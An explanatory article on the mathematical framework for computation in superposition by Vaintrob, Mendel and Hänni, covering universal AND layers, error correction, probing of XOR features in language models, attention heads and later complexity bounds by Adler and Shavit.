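# Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni's mathematical framework for computation in superposition

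## Storing features and computing with them

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, that pass from layer to layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms trained networks run, would like to interpret these activations one neuron at a time. This often fails in language models because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by assigning each property a direction in the space of activations rather than its own neuron.

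That explains how a network could store the properties, but not how it could compute with them. In early 2024 Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni published a long post, *Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, in which they wanted to show how a layer can compute new properties from ones stored in this overlapping way, without first unpacking them onto separate neurons. They described it as a rough, lightly edited version of about four months of private notes, released early because other researchers had started asking similar questions. That summer they wrote a cleaner version with Lawrence Chan. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) turned the first part of the notes into theorems and extended it to networks of many layers. It left out the notes' other main part, on the attention mechanism that moves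 information between words.

### Features, directions and interference

A text might be in French, mention a dog or contain a question. The framework calls each of these three properties a feature and treats it as either present (1) or absent (0). If a layer has only two neurons, its activations are a point in a plane. Each feature can be given an arrow of length 1 in that plane, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. These arrows are the feature vectors, and the activations for a text are the sum of the arrows whose features are present.

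The dot product of the activations with a read-off vector, which here can be the dog arrow itself, estimates whether the text mentions a dog. For a text with a dog and nothing else, the estimate is correctly 1 for "dog", but it is −1/2 for both "French" and "question", which are absent and should be 0. These errors are called interference, and they arise because three features share two dimensions.

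The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three arrows to show how decoding can fail completely. The arrows sum to zero, so a text with all three features produces the same activations as a text with none, and no decoder can tell the two apart. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that at most a small number s of the m features are present on any one input.

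Random directions tend to overlap less as the number of dimensions grows. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is a sum of d small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is 1/√d (about 0.03 for d = 1,000). The chance that it exceeds ε in size is at most 2·exp(−ε²d/2), which shrinks exponentially with d. Since m random vectors form about m²/2 pairs, the expected number of pairs whose dot product exceeds ε in size stays below 1 as long as m is below exp(ε²d/4). This gives the usual statement that d dimensions have room for about exp(Cε²d) nearly orthogonal directions, for some constant C.

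The exponential bound is useful only when ε²d is large. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, this argument guarantees about 70 billion directions in 10,000 dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions it guarantees only 12, fewer than the 1,000 exactly orthogonal directions the space already has.

Small pairwise overlaps also add up when several features are present. With s features, the interference can reach about sε in the worst case, though it is nearer √s·ε when the signs are independent. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 theorem by Garg and colleagues that if one fixed linear map has to read every combination of s features accurately, the width it needs grows almost as s², but only as the logarithm of m, the number of candidate features. The number of candidates can therefore be enormous, but having many of them present together requires much more width.

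All of this concerns storage, and a theory of storage is not enough to explain computation. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for certain families of Boolean tasks, computing features requires exponentially more neurons than representing them.

### Anthropic's toy models

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni started from work at Anthropic. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial features and showed that superposition appeared in them. Each network compressed m feature values into d numbers with a linear map. To recover the values, it applied the transpose of that map, added a constant and applied a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and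 1. Training minimised the squared error, weighted by each feature's assigned importance.

The networks kept only the d most important features when features were usually present. When features were rare, the networks stored more than d of them in overlapping directions, for example five features in a plane as the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU at the end never did this.

Shi and colleagues give an example that shows what the ReLU contributes. A single number h stores two features as the first minus the second. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature, and ReLU(−h) recovers the second. Both answers are right unless the two features are present together, when h is 0 and both look absent. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently, the total squared error averages 0.005. Storing only one feature and always answering "absent" for the other gives an average error of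 0.05, ten times as much. A purely linear readout explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

One of Anthropic's experiments did involve computation. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, which were either zero or somewhere between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious method uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would cover 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the trained networks shared neurons between features and covered more than 20.

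In one such model, some neurons weighted their features unequally. One of these neurons received a first feature with weight 2 and a second with weight −1/2, and fed the two outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. When the first feature was 1, the neuron added a correct 1 to the first output and a spurious 4 to the second. When the second feature was −1, it added a correct 1 to the second output and a spurious 1/4 to the first. Nearly all the interference was therefore from the first feature to the second output. Another neuron pushed the second output well below zero whenever the first feature would have interfered with it, and the final ReLU set the negative value to zero.

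This is a real but narrow computation on shared neurons. Hänni and colleagues describe it as "almost no computation", and each absolute value does depend on just one input. Their more important complaint is that only the middle of the model is compressed, while each of the 100 inputs and 100 outputs has its own slot. A layer deep inside a network that relies on superposition would receive features that already overlap, and would have to pass on new features in the same form. A later post from Apollo Research, where Mendel worked, makes the same point that the toy model compresses variables and reads them out again, but does not compute on them in compressed form.

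Hänni and colleagues also say that the earlier models need features of declining importance. This is true of the absolute-value experiment but not in general, since Elhage and colleagues found superposition among 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions.

One reader of the 2024 post, until then a vocal critic of the whole idea of superposition, gave a good reason why computation matters. If a network can only store superposed variables and look them up again, the concept of superposition is unnecessary, because one can describe the layer by its d ordinary coordinates and call those a compressed summary. But if the network can run general programs on the superposed variables themselves, the d coordinates would be a poor description of what it is doing. The post tentatively persuaded this reader that such programs are possible.

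### What counts as having a feature available

Hänni and colleagues compare three tests for whether a layer has computed a feature. One needs such a test before asking how many features a layer can compute.

The standard test is linear separability. A feature passes if some read-off vector gives a higher number, by any margin, on every input where the feature is present than on every input where it is absent.

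Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni's own test is ε-linear representation, which requires the dot product with the read-off vector, plus an optional constant, to be within ε of the feature's true value, 0 or 1, on every input. The three arrows in the plane meet this test with ε = 1/6 if at most one feature is present at a time. For example, if the read-off vector is the dog arrow shrunk to two thirds of its length and the constant is 1/6, the result is 5/6 for a dog, −1/6 for either of the other features and 1/6 for an empty text.

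The third test formalises Anthropic's approach. It reads features through a ReLU and requires the error, summed over all features, to be small on average over the inputs. The two features sharing one number have a small error on this test when they are rare. They fail the ε-linear test for any ε below 1/2 if they can occur together, since "both" and "neither" give identical activations. Reading m features through ReLUs also requires another layer with m neurons, one for each feature, but superposition is meant to avoid needing that many.

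Separability alone does not guarantee that the next layer can compute with the features. The framework's basic unit is the MLP layer, which applies a linear map, adds a bias, and applies a ReLU to each neuron. Hänni and colleagues state a theorem that two features can each be separable even though no MLP layer, however wide, makes their AND separable. In their example, the activations are the points (x, y) of a square centred on the origin, and the first feature is present when x > 0 and the second when y > 0.

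The example does not work as printed, because three neurons can compute the smaller of x and y, as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − y), and this is positive exactly when both features are present. The theorem still holds after a small repair, which is to count the second feature as present when y ≥ 0. Any MLP layer followed by a dot product gives a score that varies continuously over the square. For every small positive η, the point (η, ½) has both features and (½, −η) lacks the second, so (η, ½) must score higher. As η shrinks to zero, continuity implies that (0, ½) must score at least as high as (½, 0). This is a contradiction, because (½, 0) has both features and (0, ½) lacks the first, so (½, 0) must score higher.

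The repaired theorem depends on what happens exactly at a boundary, which is a technicality. The underlying problem, which also affects the original example, is that points with and without a feature can lie arbitrarily close together. No layer with finite weights can map such points to values near 1 and near 0. The AND may be separable in principle, but any noise would be larger than the margin.

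This problem does not arise for features that pass the ε-linear test. To compute the AND of two such features, a neuron adds their estimates, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The result is within 2ε of 1 if both features are present, and at most 2ε otherwise. When ε is below 1/4, there is a gap between the two cases, so a second neuron can clip the result to exactly 0 or 1, which lets one AND feed into another. Each AND computed this way uses one or two neurons. The framework's central construction, the universal AND, shares those neurons among ANDs.

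### The quarrel with squared error

Anthropic's toy models minimised squared error, and sparse autoencoders typically do too. Sparse autoencoders are tools meant to recover a network's features by rewriting its activations as sums of a few learned directions. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni think squared error is the wrong measure when the goal is further computation.

Suppose a layer should compute the AND of every pair of 1,000 features, which gives 499,500 outputs. On an input with exactly two features present, one output should be 1 and the rest 0. A layer that outputs 0 everywhere has a squared error of 1. A layer whose outputs are all too high by 0.01 has a squared error of 499,500 × 0.0001, or about 50, even though its outputs clearly show which AND is true and the all-zero outputs don't. With errors of 0.01, the all-zero layer has the lower squared error once there are more than 10,000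 outputs, which takes only 142 features.

The example makes the second answer look slightly better than it is. That answer's errors all have the same sign, so a later neuron that adds up 100 of the entries would collect an error of 1, as large as the signal. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni accept that the tolerable noise depends on what later layers do with the values, and say they would like a better model of how errors propagate. But their verdict seems clearly right for a later neuron that reads only a few entries.

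The choice of measure also changes how much superposition one should expect to find. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni consider a layer with d dimensions and an unlimited supply of features, of which one is present at a time, and ask how many the layer should store to minimize squared error. Storing one more feature removes an error of about 1 on the inputs where it is present, but adds squared interference of about 1/d with each of the n features already stored. Once n reaches roughly d, the added interference outweighs the error removed. Training can find better directions than random ones, and in their experiments the best number of features grew roughly as d log d. For 10,000 dimensions, that is on the order of 100,000 features, ignoring constants, whereas 70 billion fit if the only requirement is that overlaps stay below 0.1. If they are right, toy models trained on squared error could show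 far less superposition than a network can use.

Another reader replied that squared error is used because one can train on it. Gradient descent needs a loss that falls smoothly as the answers improve, and a rule under which an answer is either within ε or not provides no slope. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni do not dispute this. They had already written in their post that such a loss would be useless for training, and they use ε-accuracy only to define success. As a compromise, they suggested raising the errors to a higher power than 2. With fourth powers, the answer that is off by 0.01 everywhere has a loss of about 0.005, while the blank answer still has a loss of 1.

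## Computing every pairwise AND in one narrow layer

The universal AND task, or U-AND, requires one MLP layer to compute the AND of every pair of m features, of which at most s are present on any input. The layer's d neurons must represent the ANDs ε-linearly, with d as small as possible. In the basic version, each feature has its own input coordinate, and only the ANDs have to share neurons.

Computing every pairwise AND is easy with one neuron, ReLU(x + y − 1), for each pair of features x and y. For m features, this takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features.

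Even without the layer, a linear read-off of the input can approximate the AND of two features x and y, but its worst-case error is at least 1/4. The read-off (x + y)/2 − 1/4 achieves this minimum, giving 3/4 when both features are present, 1/4 when only one is, and −1/4 when neither is. To see why no linear read-off can do better, hold the other features fixed. The read-off's values for "neither" and "both" must then have the same sum as its values for "only x" and "only y". The correct values sum to 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so the sizes of the four errors add up to at least 1, and at least one error must be 1/4 or larger.

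An error of 1/4 still lets us tell whether a single AND is true, but it is too large for further computation. Suppose a later layer has to compute how many of "x₁ and x₂" and "x₃ and x₄" are true. Adding the two linear read-offs gives (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)/2, which depends only on how many of the four features are present. It is 1/2 both when only x₁ and x₂ are present, where the right answer is 1, and when only x₁ and x₃ are present, where the right answer is 0.

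A probe with its own ReLU could read each AND exactly from the input. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni accept that this version of the objection is partly right, but answer that a powerful enough probe finds everything in the input. A probe as large as GPT-3 could find in the embedded text whatever GPT-3 later computes from it.

### Sharing neurons between pairs

Each feature's weight into each neuron is set at random, to 1 with some small probability p and to 0 otherwise, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs the number of present features connected to it (those with weight 1) minus one, or 0 if none of them is present. The readout for the AND of features i and j is the average output of all the neurons connected to both.

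With m = 1,000 features, d = 10,000 neurons and a connection probability of p = 0.1, each neuron is connected to about 100 features. Any two features share about 100 neurons (10,000 × 0.1²), any three share about 10, and any four share about 1.

| Features present | Outputs of the 100 shared neurons | Read-off | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| i and j | all output 1 | 1 | 1 |
| i, j and one other | 90 output 1, 10 output 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
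| i and one other | 10 output 1, the rest 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| two others | 1 outputs 1, the rest 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The same layer serves all 499,500 pairs with about a fiftieth of the neurons that the one-per-pair solution needs.

Errors in the read-off come from the other features present, each of which connects to a fraction p of the shared neurons. If i is present without j, up to s − 1 others each add an error of about p. If both are present, up to s − 2 others do the same. If neither is present, a shared neuron fires only if it is connected to at least two of the others, so the error is at most about s²p²/2.

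All of these errors shrink as p shrinks, but p cannot be too small. Each pair shares about dp² neurons, so once p falls below 1/√d, many pairs share none. Hänni and colleagues choose p = log²m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴m shared neurons and an error on the order of s·log²m/√d. The error depends on m only through log m, so the width needed for a fixed s and ε grows as a power of log m, while the width of the one-per-pair solution grows as m².

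The logarithms are needed because the guarantee covers every pair and every allowed input, so average counts are not enough. In the example, 1,000 features form 166 million triples. In a typical random draw, the triple with the most shared neurons would share more than 30 instead of 10, and the worst error with two features present would be roughly 0.3 instead of 0.1. The construction would then be no better than the linear read-off in the worst case, though much better on typical inputs. The errors are all upward, so subtracting a constant would halve the worst one. With log⁴m shared neurons expected, the chance that a given pair's count is off by more than log³m is below 2·exp(−log²m/3). This bound eventually falls faster than any power of 1/m, so it stays negligible even when summed over all pairs.

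These logarithmic factors are large. The stated width is on the order of log⁸m/ε², and log₂⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, as Shi and colleagues note. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times as many as a layer with one neuron per pair. The exponent of 8 is higher than necessary, since the paper's own bounds for the separate cases give only log⁴m/ε², or about 16 million neurons. Both formulas leave out constants, so these figures don't predict actual widths.

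The formula for p has the same problem. One commenter on the 2024 post noticed that for m = d = 100 the formula gives a "probability" of about 2.1. With m = d and natural logarithms, it falls below 1 only at around 5,500 neurons. In the worked example it would give 0.48 instead of 0.1, and a single stray feature would then shift a read-off by about a half. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow without limit, so p has to be chosen by hand at realistic sizes.

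One can also question whether this is superposition at all, since each neuron has an exact description, "at least two of these 100 features are present", and one could say that the layer computes 10,000 such properties on 10,000 neurons. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni concede that this description can even be shorter. When d = m, listing each neuron's features takes about m^1.5 bits, ignoring logarithms, while listing the neurons that belong to each AND takes about m². They would prefer the neuron-by-neuron description if a later layer used "at least two of these 100" as a meaningful property. They prefer the ANDs when the neurons' feature sets look arbitrary and later layers read particular pairs. The better description therefore depends on what the rest of the network does with the outputs, and can't be determined from the weights of one layer alone.

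### From AND to other functions

The exclusive or (XOR) of two features x and y is 1 when exactly one of them is present. It equals x + y − 2·AND(x, y), so accurate ANDs also provide every pairwise XOR, with about twice the AND's error plus any error in reading x and y. This requires the original features to remain available. In the construction above, they can't be read from the layer's outputs alone, because every neuron outputs 0 when only one feature is present. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, keeps x and y available by adding each layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input.

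XOR matters because it cannot be read linearly from the input, even in the weakest sense. The four on/off combinations of two features are the corners of a square. A straight line can separate the "both" corner from the other three (AND) or the "neither" corner from the other three (OR), but XOR requires separating one diagonal pair of corners from the other, which no straight line can do.

ANDs of more than two features work the same way. For an AND of k features, the bias becomes −(k − 1), so a neuron fires only if at least k of its features are present. The connection probability p must rise to about log²m/d^(1/k), because otherwise many groups of k features would have no neuron in common. Hänni and colleagues give a width on the order of k/ε², ignoring logarithms, but their sketched construction seems to need more. If k − 1 members of the group and one outsider are present, a fraction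 p of the group's neurons fire wrongly, so an error below ε requires a width of about (log²m/ε)^k. For fixed k and ε, this width is still only a power of log m.

Neurons with a bias of −1 can also compute ANDs of more than two features if p is high enough for larger groups of features to share neurons. For three features, the read-off is the sum of the read-offs for the three pairs minus the average output of the neurons connected to all three features. If all three features are present, this gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. If only two are present, it gives 1 − 1 = 0.

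Any Boolean function of k features is a weighted sum of ANDs of up to k of them, plus a constant. The AND of a single feature is the feature itself. For example, the majority of three features is the sum of the three pairwise ANDs minus twice the triple AND. One layer can therefore make every Boolean function of a few features linearly readable. The number of features has to be small because the errors in the ANDs also add up. For the XOR of k features, the absolute values of the weights sum to (3^k − 1)/2, which is 4 for two features but 29,524 for ten.

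### Random layers already do it

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer represents U-AND when its weights are random, as in a network before training, rather than chosen for the task. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, and the biases are zero. To read the AND of i and j, one adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights for i and j have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of the rest, and multiplies by a constant.

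If j is absent, its weights don't affect the outputs. Their signs are random, so each neuron's output is as likely to be added as subtracted, and the total averages zero. If both features are present, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite sign partly cancel. The ReLU removes the negative inputs, but the positive ones are larger when the signs agree. For weights with a standard deviation of 1 and no other features present, neurons with matching signs output about 0.80 on average and the others about 0.33. The subtraction leaves this difference, which the constant scales to 1. The remaining error is sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√d, so a width of about 1/ε² is enough, again ignoring logarithms.

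The full proof assumes that all activation vectors have nearly the same length, a condition that the short statement of the theorem does not make explicit. For nearly orthogonal features, this means that about the same number are present each time. The condition is needed because the difference between the two groups of neurons shrinks as more features are present, roughly as one over the square root of their number. With a constant chosen for inputs with two features, the output on inputs with ten would be about a third instead of 1. Without the assumption, the proof adds two layers that equalise the lengths first.

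Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni had already seen signs of this in an experiment. They trained small networks on U-AND and on the corresponding XOR task, with 100 features and 100 neurons. Then they replaced the first layer with fresh random weights, froze it, and trained only the read-offs. The errors were about as small as before. For AND, nearly all were below 1/4, the error a linear read-off achieves without any layer. They called this evidence weak because they had no clear standard for how small an error should count as success. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) ran a similar test with far more neurons, 10,000 in one case, and found that read-offs trained on a frozen random layer followed much the same pattern as those trained together with the layer.

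If random layers generally behave this way, a network would not need to learn the universal AND itself, only a read-off for each AND it uses. The other ANDs could also be read off, even if the network never used them.

### What a probe can read and what a model uses

This matters for probing, a standard interpretability method. A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activations, and researchers often take a successful probe as a sign that the model represents the property. In January 2024 Sam Marks, in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, reported a result that makes such successes hard to interpret. Rohin Shah had suggested that language models linearly represent XORs even when they have no obvious reason to, and Marks set out to refute this because he thought it absurd.

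Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B true and false statements about where cities are, some of them negated ("is not in"). Half the statements began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Marks then trained probes on the activations at the final full stop. One property tested was whether a statement starts with "Alice" or contains a negation, but not both. This property has no plausible use, yet the probes classified it almost perfectly, as they did every other XOR that Marks tried. Someone who tried a comparable test on a different model got above 90% on the two underlying features but at most 75% on their XOR. The 75% is weak evidence that the model represents the XOR, because an OR probe agrees with XOR on three of the four combinations and so would score the same without it.

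Hänni and colleagues suggest that their random-layer theorem could explain the finding, but Marks had already rejected chance as an explanation after probing a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights. Shuffling destroys what the model has learned but keeps many of the weights' statistics. In a commenter's test with ten random ReLU layers, XORs were readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature. This conflicts with the theorem less than it seems to, because every feature in that test was always +1 or −1, so all of them were active. The theorem's error grows with the number of active features, and it gives no guarantee when all of them are active.

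Marks tentatively favoured a different account, in which the model computes many useful features that happen to correlate weakly with the AND of the two properties, and a probe combines them. Another commenter proposed that the model represents each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, which would be enough for a probe to recover the XOR. In both accounts, the XOR is a by-product of computation the model learned for other reasons, and the model need not use it. Both also fit the shuffling result better than chance does.

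The XORs also raised a puzzle about why probes ever work on new data. If a probe for truth is trained only on statements that start with "Alice:", then "true" and "exactly one of true and Alice" are opposites on every training example, so a truth probe and an XOR probe with its sign reversed fit the data equally well. If both directions were equally prominent, the probe would learn an equal mixture of the two and do no better than guessing on statements that start with "Bob:". Marks found that the truth probe did work well on those statements, although probes trained on plain statements did less well on negated ones.

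The likely reason is that XORs are represented more weakly. In Marks's data, the presence of a negation showed up along the first principal component of the activations and the presence of "Alice" along the third, but their XOR showed up only from the sixth onward. Newgas derives a similar result from a small U-AND circuit, where the weight vector needed to read an XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the one for a single feature. Standard probe training penalises large weights and so favours single features. XORs would then do little harm to most probes, but a probe trained to detect an XOR would still find it.

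Later work has focused less on XORs than on how to tell whether a model uses the information a probe reads. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two established checks. Control tasks give words random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. Removal tests, such as one by Elazar and colleagues, delete the direction a probe has found and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. Only removal tests address whether the model uses the information, since a probe can pass a control task by reading a real property that the model does not use.

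*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies a removal test to a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. The study split the probe's direction into features from a sparse autoencoder, then ranked them by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's behaviour depended on them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Removing the probe-only features mainly disturbed the probe's reading.

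## Deep circuits, attention and the limits proved since

The basic U-AND layer receives each feature on its own input coordinate. Deep in a network that relies on superposition, the m features already share d dimensions, and a layer has to estimate each one with a dot product. If the feature vectors point in random directions, each feature that is present shifts the estimate of every absent feature by about 1/√d, up or down at random.

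With 10,000 dimensions, one such shift is about 0.01. But a U-AND neuron adds up the estimates of all the features that feed into it. Each of the m features does so with probability p, so there are about pm of these estimates. Their random shifts partly cancel, leaving noise of about √(pm/d). Once pm exceeds about d, the noise is as large as the signal and the neuron misfires. Since p still can't fall much below 1/√d, m can't exceed about d^1.5. For 10,000 neurons this is a million features, ignoring constants and logarithms.

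A U-AND layer also produces too many outputs for a second U-AND layer to use. Even if d features start on separate coordinates, one layer computes about d²/2 ANDs, and the next could take in only about d^1.5 of them.

### Computing only some of the ANDs

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni therefore gave up on computing every AND. For each AND the network needs, they pick a small random set of neurons and connect both features to all of them. If the network needs E ANDs, each neuron helps compute about E/d of them and takes input from about 2E/d features. The number of inputs per neuron has to stay below about d, so E can be as large as about d².

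A feature that belongs to many of the chosen pairs connects to a large share of the neurons. When two such features are present together, neurons fire throughout the layer and drown out the other ANDs. Hänni and colleagues handle this by splitting the list of pairs into batches and, where a batch has such features, giving each of them its own block of neurons.

Neurons that square their input, instead of applying a ReLU, would greatly raise the limit. The AND of two features is the product of their values, and the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 writes that product in terms of squares. With r input dimensions, r² squaring neurons are enough to compute every product of two coordinates, and therefore every product of two feature estimates. A layer of d such neurons can compute all the ANDs of as many features as fit into √d dimensions, a number that grows exponentially with √d. The advantage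 appears only in very wide layers. With overlaps below 0.1, the earlier bound for random directions doesn't guarantee more than d^1.5 features until d passes 100 million.

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni left open whether ReLU neurons could do as well. The later paper partly answered this with a corollary that lets m be any fixed power of d, such as d⁵. The corollary relies on the layer with random weights, where each read-off averages out the noise of all d neurons. It covers only a single layer and inputs with exactly s features present.

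The same paper gives two other widths for U-AND on superposed inputs. The abstract gives m^(2/3), which is the d^1.5 limit solved for d, and deep circuits need this width. Theorem 2 gives √m/ε², but its proof sketch reuses the neurons with weights of 0 and 1. With m = d² features, such a neuron would pick up noise of about d^(1/4), which is ten times the signal at 10,000 neurons, so the sketch does not establish the theorem's width.

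### Cleaning up between layers

A single layer can tolerate errors of a few hundredths, but errors build up over many layers. If every layer doubled the error, as can happen when two estimates are added, an error of 0.01 would exceed 1/2 after six layers, and the estimates would no longer show whether a feature was present or absent.

Hänni and colleagues prevent this with an error-correction layer, which first estimates every feature with a dot product. It then adds each estimate to a random set of about √(d/s) neurons, with a random sign for each neuron. Finally, it rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. The rounding function is a staircase that is flat within 1/3 of each whole number, and eight ReLUs are enough to build it.

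If noise moves a neuron by less than 1/3, rounding removes the noise completely. A later layer can read a feature by undoing the signs and averaging the neurons in the feature's set. The remaining error comes from neurons that this set shares with the sets of other present features. Two random sets of this size typically share at most one neuron, so the new error is about √(s/d), regardless of how noisy the input was.

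The correction works only if the input errors are small enough. When s is small, each neuron receives estimates of about m/√d features. If each estimate is off by ε, the random signs make the errors partly cancel, leaving a total error of about ε·m^(1/2)/d^(1/4). This total stays below a constant only if ε is below about d^(1/4)/m^(1/2). Estimates from random directions are already off by about 1/√d, so this bound must be at least that large, which again limits m to about d^1.5.

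Because of the constants, the construction needs very wide layers before it saves any neurons, even without counting the eight ReLUs for each rounded value. With a million features and 10,000 neurons, each neuron receives 10,000 estimates that are off by about 0.01, so its noise is about 1, three times what the rounding can remove. Reducing the noise to 0.1 means cutting the number of features to 10,000, no more than the number of neurons. With a million neurons, the same noise level allows ten million features.

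Hänni and colleagues prove their main theorem by alternating AND layers with correction layers. The theorem covers Boolean circuits with m gates in each layer, at most two inputs to each gate, and at most s gates on at any layer. The number of layers can be any fixed power of m. A network of width about m^(2/3)·s², with two layers for each layer of the circuit, computes the circuit's outputs to within ε. When m is a million, the factor s² cancels the whole saving over a network of width m once s reaches ten.

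The theorem allows the network to fail on a negligible fraction of inputs, one that shrinks faster than any power of 1/m. This exception arises because the weights are random, and for each input there is a tiny chance that the weights drawn will fail on it. If s is fixed, there are fewer than about m^s possible inputs, and Hänni and colleagues show that one choice of weights can then work for all of them.

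The limit on s also excludes many circuits. The negation of a rare feature is nearly always present, so a circuit can't store many negations. Circuits of randomly chosen ANDs fail because too few of the ANDs are on. With ten of a million features present, a layer of a million random ANDs would have an average of 0.00009 of them on, so the circuit would almost always be inactive after one layer. A useful deep circuit therefore has to combine features that tend to occur together.

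The supporting proofs are unfinished in the August 2024 version. The main theorem has only a three-sentence proof sketch. The appendix still contains reminders such as "EXPAND", and some sentences break off, including the one about splitting any list of pairs into manageable batches. The conclusion seems more secure than the written proof, because the noise estimates for the correction layer are easy to check and researchers at MIT reached a similar conclusion at about the same time with a different construction.

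### Attention heads

The original notes apply the same idea to attention, but their argument is heuristic, not a proof. An attention head computes a score for each pair of words, which determines how much one word draws on the other. The matrix that produces the score has rank at most d_head, the head's internal width. Suppose the score should count matches from a list of feature pairs, such as "Will" at the earlier word and "Smith" at the later one. If the head gives each pair its own rank-one term, it can check only d_head unrelated pairs. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni add up terms for many more pairs and use a random projection to reduce the sum to rank d_head. For N pairs, this produces noise of about √(N/(d_head·d_resid)), where d_resid is the width of the activations, so the head can check about d_head·d_resid pairs. In GPT-2 small this is 49,152 instead of 64, ignoring logarithmic factors.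 Each feature can appear in at most about d_head of the pairs. One commenter objected that attention needs only the right word to score highest, and showed that two dimensions are enough to find repeated words. The reply was that this works because a position holds exactly one word, whereas several features can be present at once.

### How much any network could compute

The d^1.5 limit applies only to particular constructions. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit for all constructions by counting tasks. Suppose one network design must be able to compute any list of m′ ANDs, given the right parameter settings. Different lists need different settings, so there must be at least as many settings as lists, and specifying a setting takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A network with a few d × d weight matrices has on the order of d² parameters.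 If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, d must be at least about √(m′ log m′).

For example, specifying one of the possible orderings of a million features takes 18.5 million bits. At 16 bits per parameter, a single square weight matrix would have to be at least 1,075 neurons wide to hold them. The argument applies to any type of neuron, and a bound of the same order holds even if the network is wrong on a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is below half.

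Adler and Shavit's bound seems to contradict the U-AND result, in which a width that grows only as a power of log m is enough for all m(m − 1)/2 ANDs. They acknowledge that U-AND beats their bound and note that U-AND's inputs and outputs are not in superposition. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also state that the bound applies either way.

The bound is the logarithm of the number of tasks that the design has to cover, so it is zero for U-AND, which is one fixed task. The bound for outputs in any order is proportional to m′ log(M/m′), where M is the number of all possible pairs, so it also falls to zero when the network computes all of them (m′ = M). A U-AND layer doesn't need to store which ANDs matter, but a later layer that uses some of them does. This is also why squaring neurons can handle exponentially many features without breaking the bound.

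Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches their limit. It computes any chosen list of m′ ANDs without error, using about √m′·log m′ neurons per layer and a constant number of layers. Its outputs can be used as inputs to another round of ANDs.

The construction allows m to exceed d^1.5 by representing each feature on far fewer neurons, about log m. Two features usually share no neurons, so most absent features read as exactly 0, whereas with random directions every absent feature reads as slightly off. The few remaining errors are larger, up to about 1/log m, but the total noise in a neuron that sums many estimates is smaller, about m log²m/d². Rounding can remove this noise as long as m stays below about d²/log²m.

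Adler and Shavit give an AND its own random set of neurons, as in the chosen-pairs method, only if each of its two features appears in at most m′^(1/4) of the ANDs. For pairs of more popular features, they assign the random sets to the features instead, as in the original U-AND layer. Pairs with one feature of each kind need additional machinery, including a gate that detects when two popular features are present at once.

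The basic version of this method allows two features to be present at once, and extending it to s features multiplies the number of neurons needed by about s·2^s·log m. For ten features, s·2^s is about 10,000, whereas the corresponding factor in Hänni and colleagues' theorem is s² = 100. Some sparsity is probably unavoidable, because a single layer that computed the ANDs on all inputs, sparse or not, with even modestly fewer neurons than outputs would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption about how fast algorithms can be.

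### From gates to small networks

Later in 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel replaced the AND gates with small neural networks. They wanted to fit many of these into one large network, provided only a few run on any one input. They concluded that the small networks can't have more parameters in total than the large one, although they can have far more neurons.

Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, found that the original calculation underestimated how noise builds up from layer to layer. They repaired the construction, and the conclusion about parameters still holds. The original post has carried a note about the mistake since August 2025.

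The noise passes through small networks that should be inactive. Active networks leak signals into them through shared neurons. The inactive networks' weights still process these signals and pass the results back to the active networks in the next layer. Since most of the small networks are inactive at any time, this noise could quickly overwhelm the signal.

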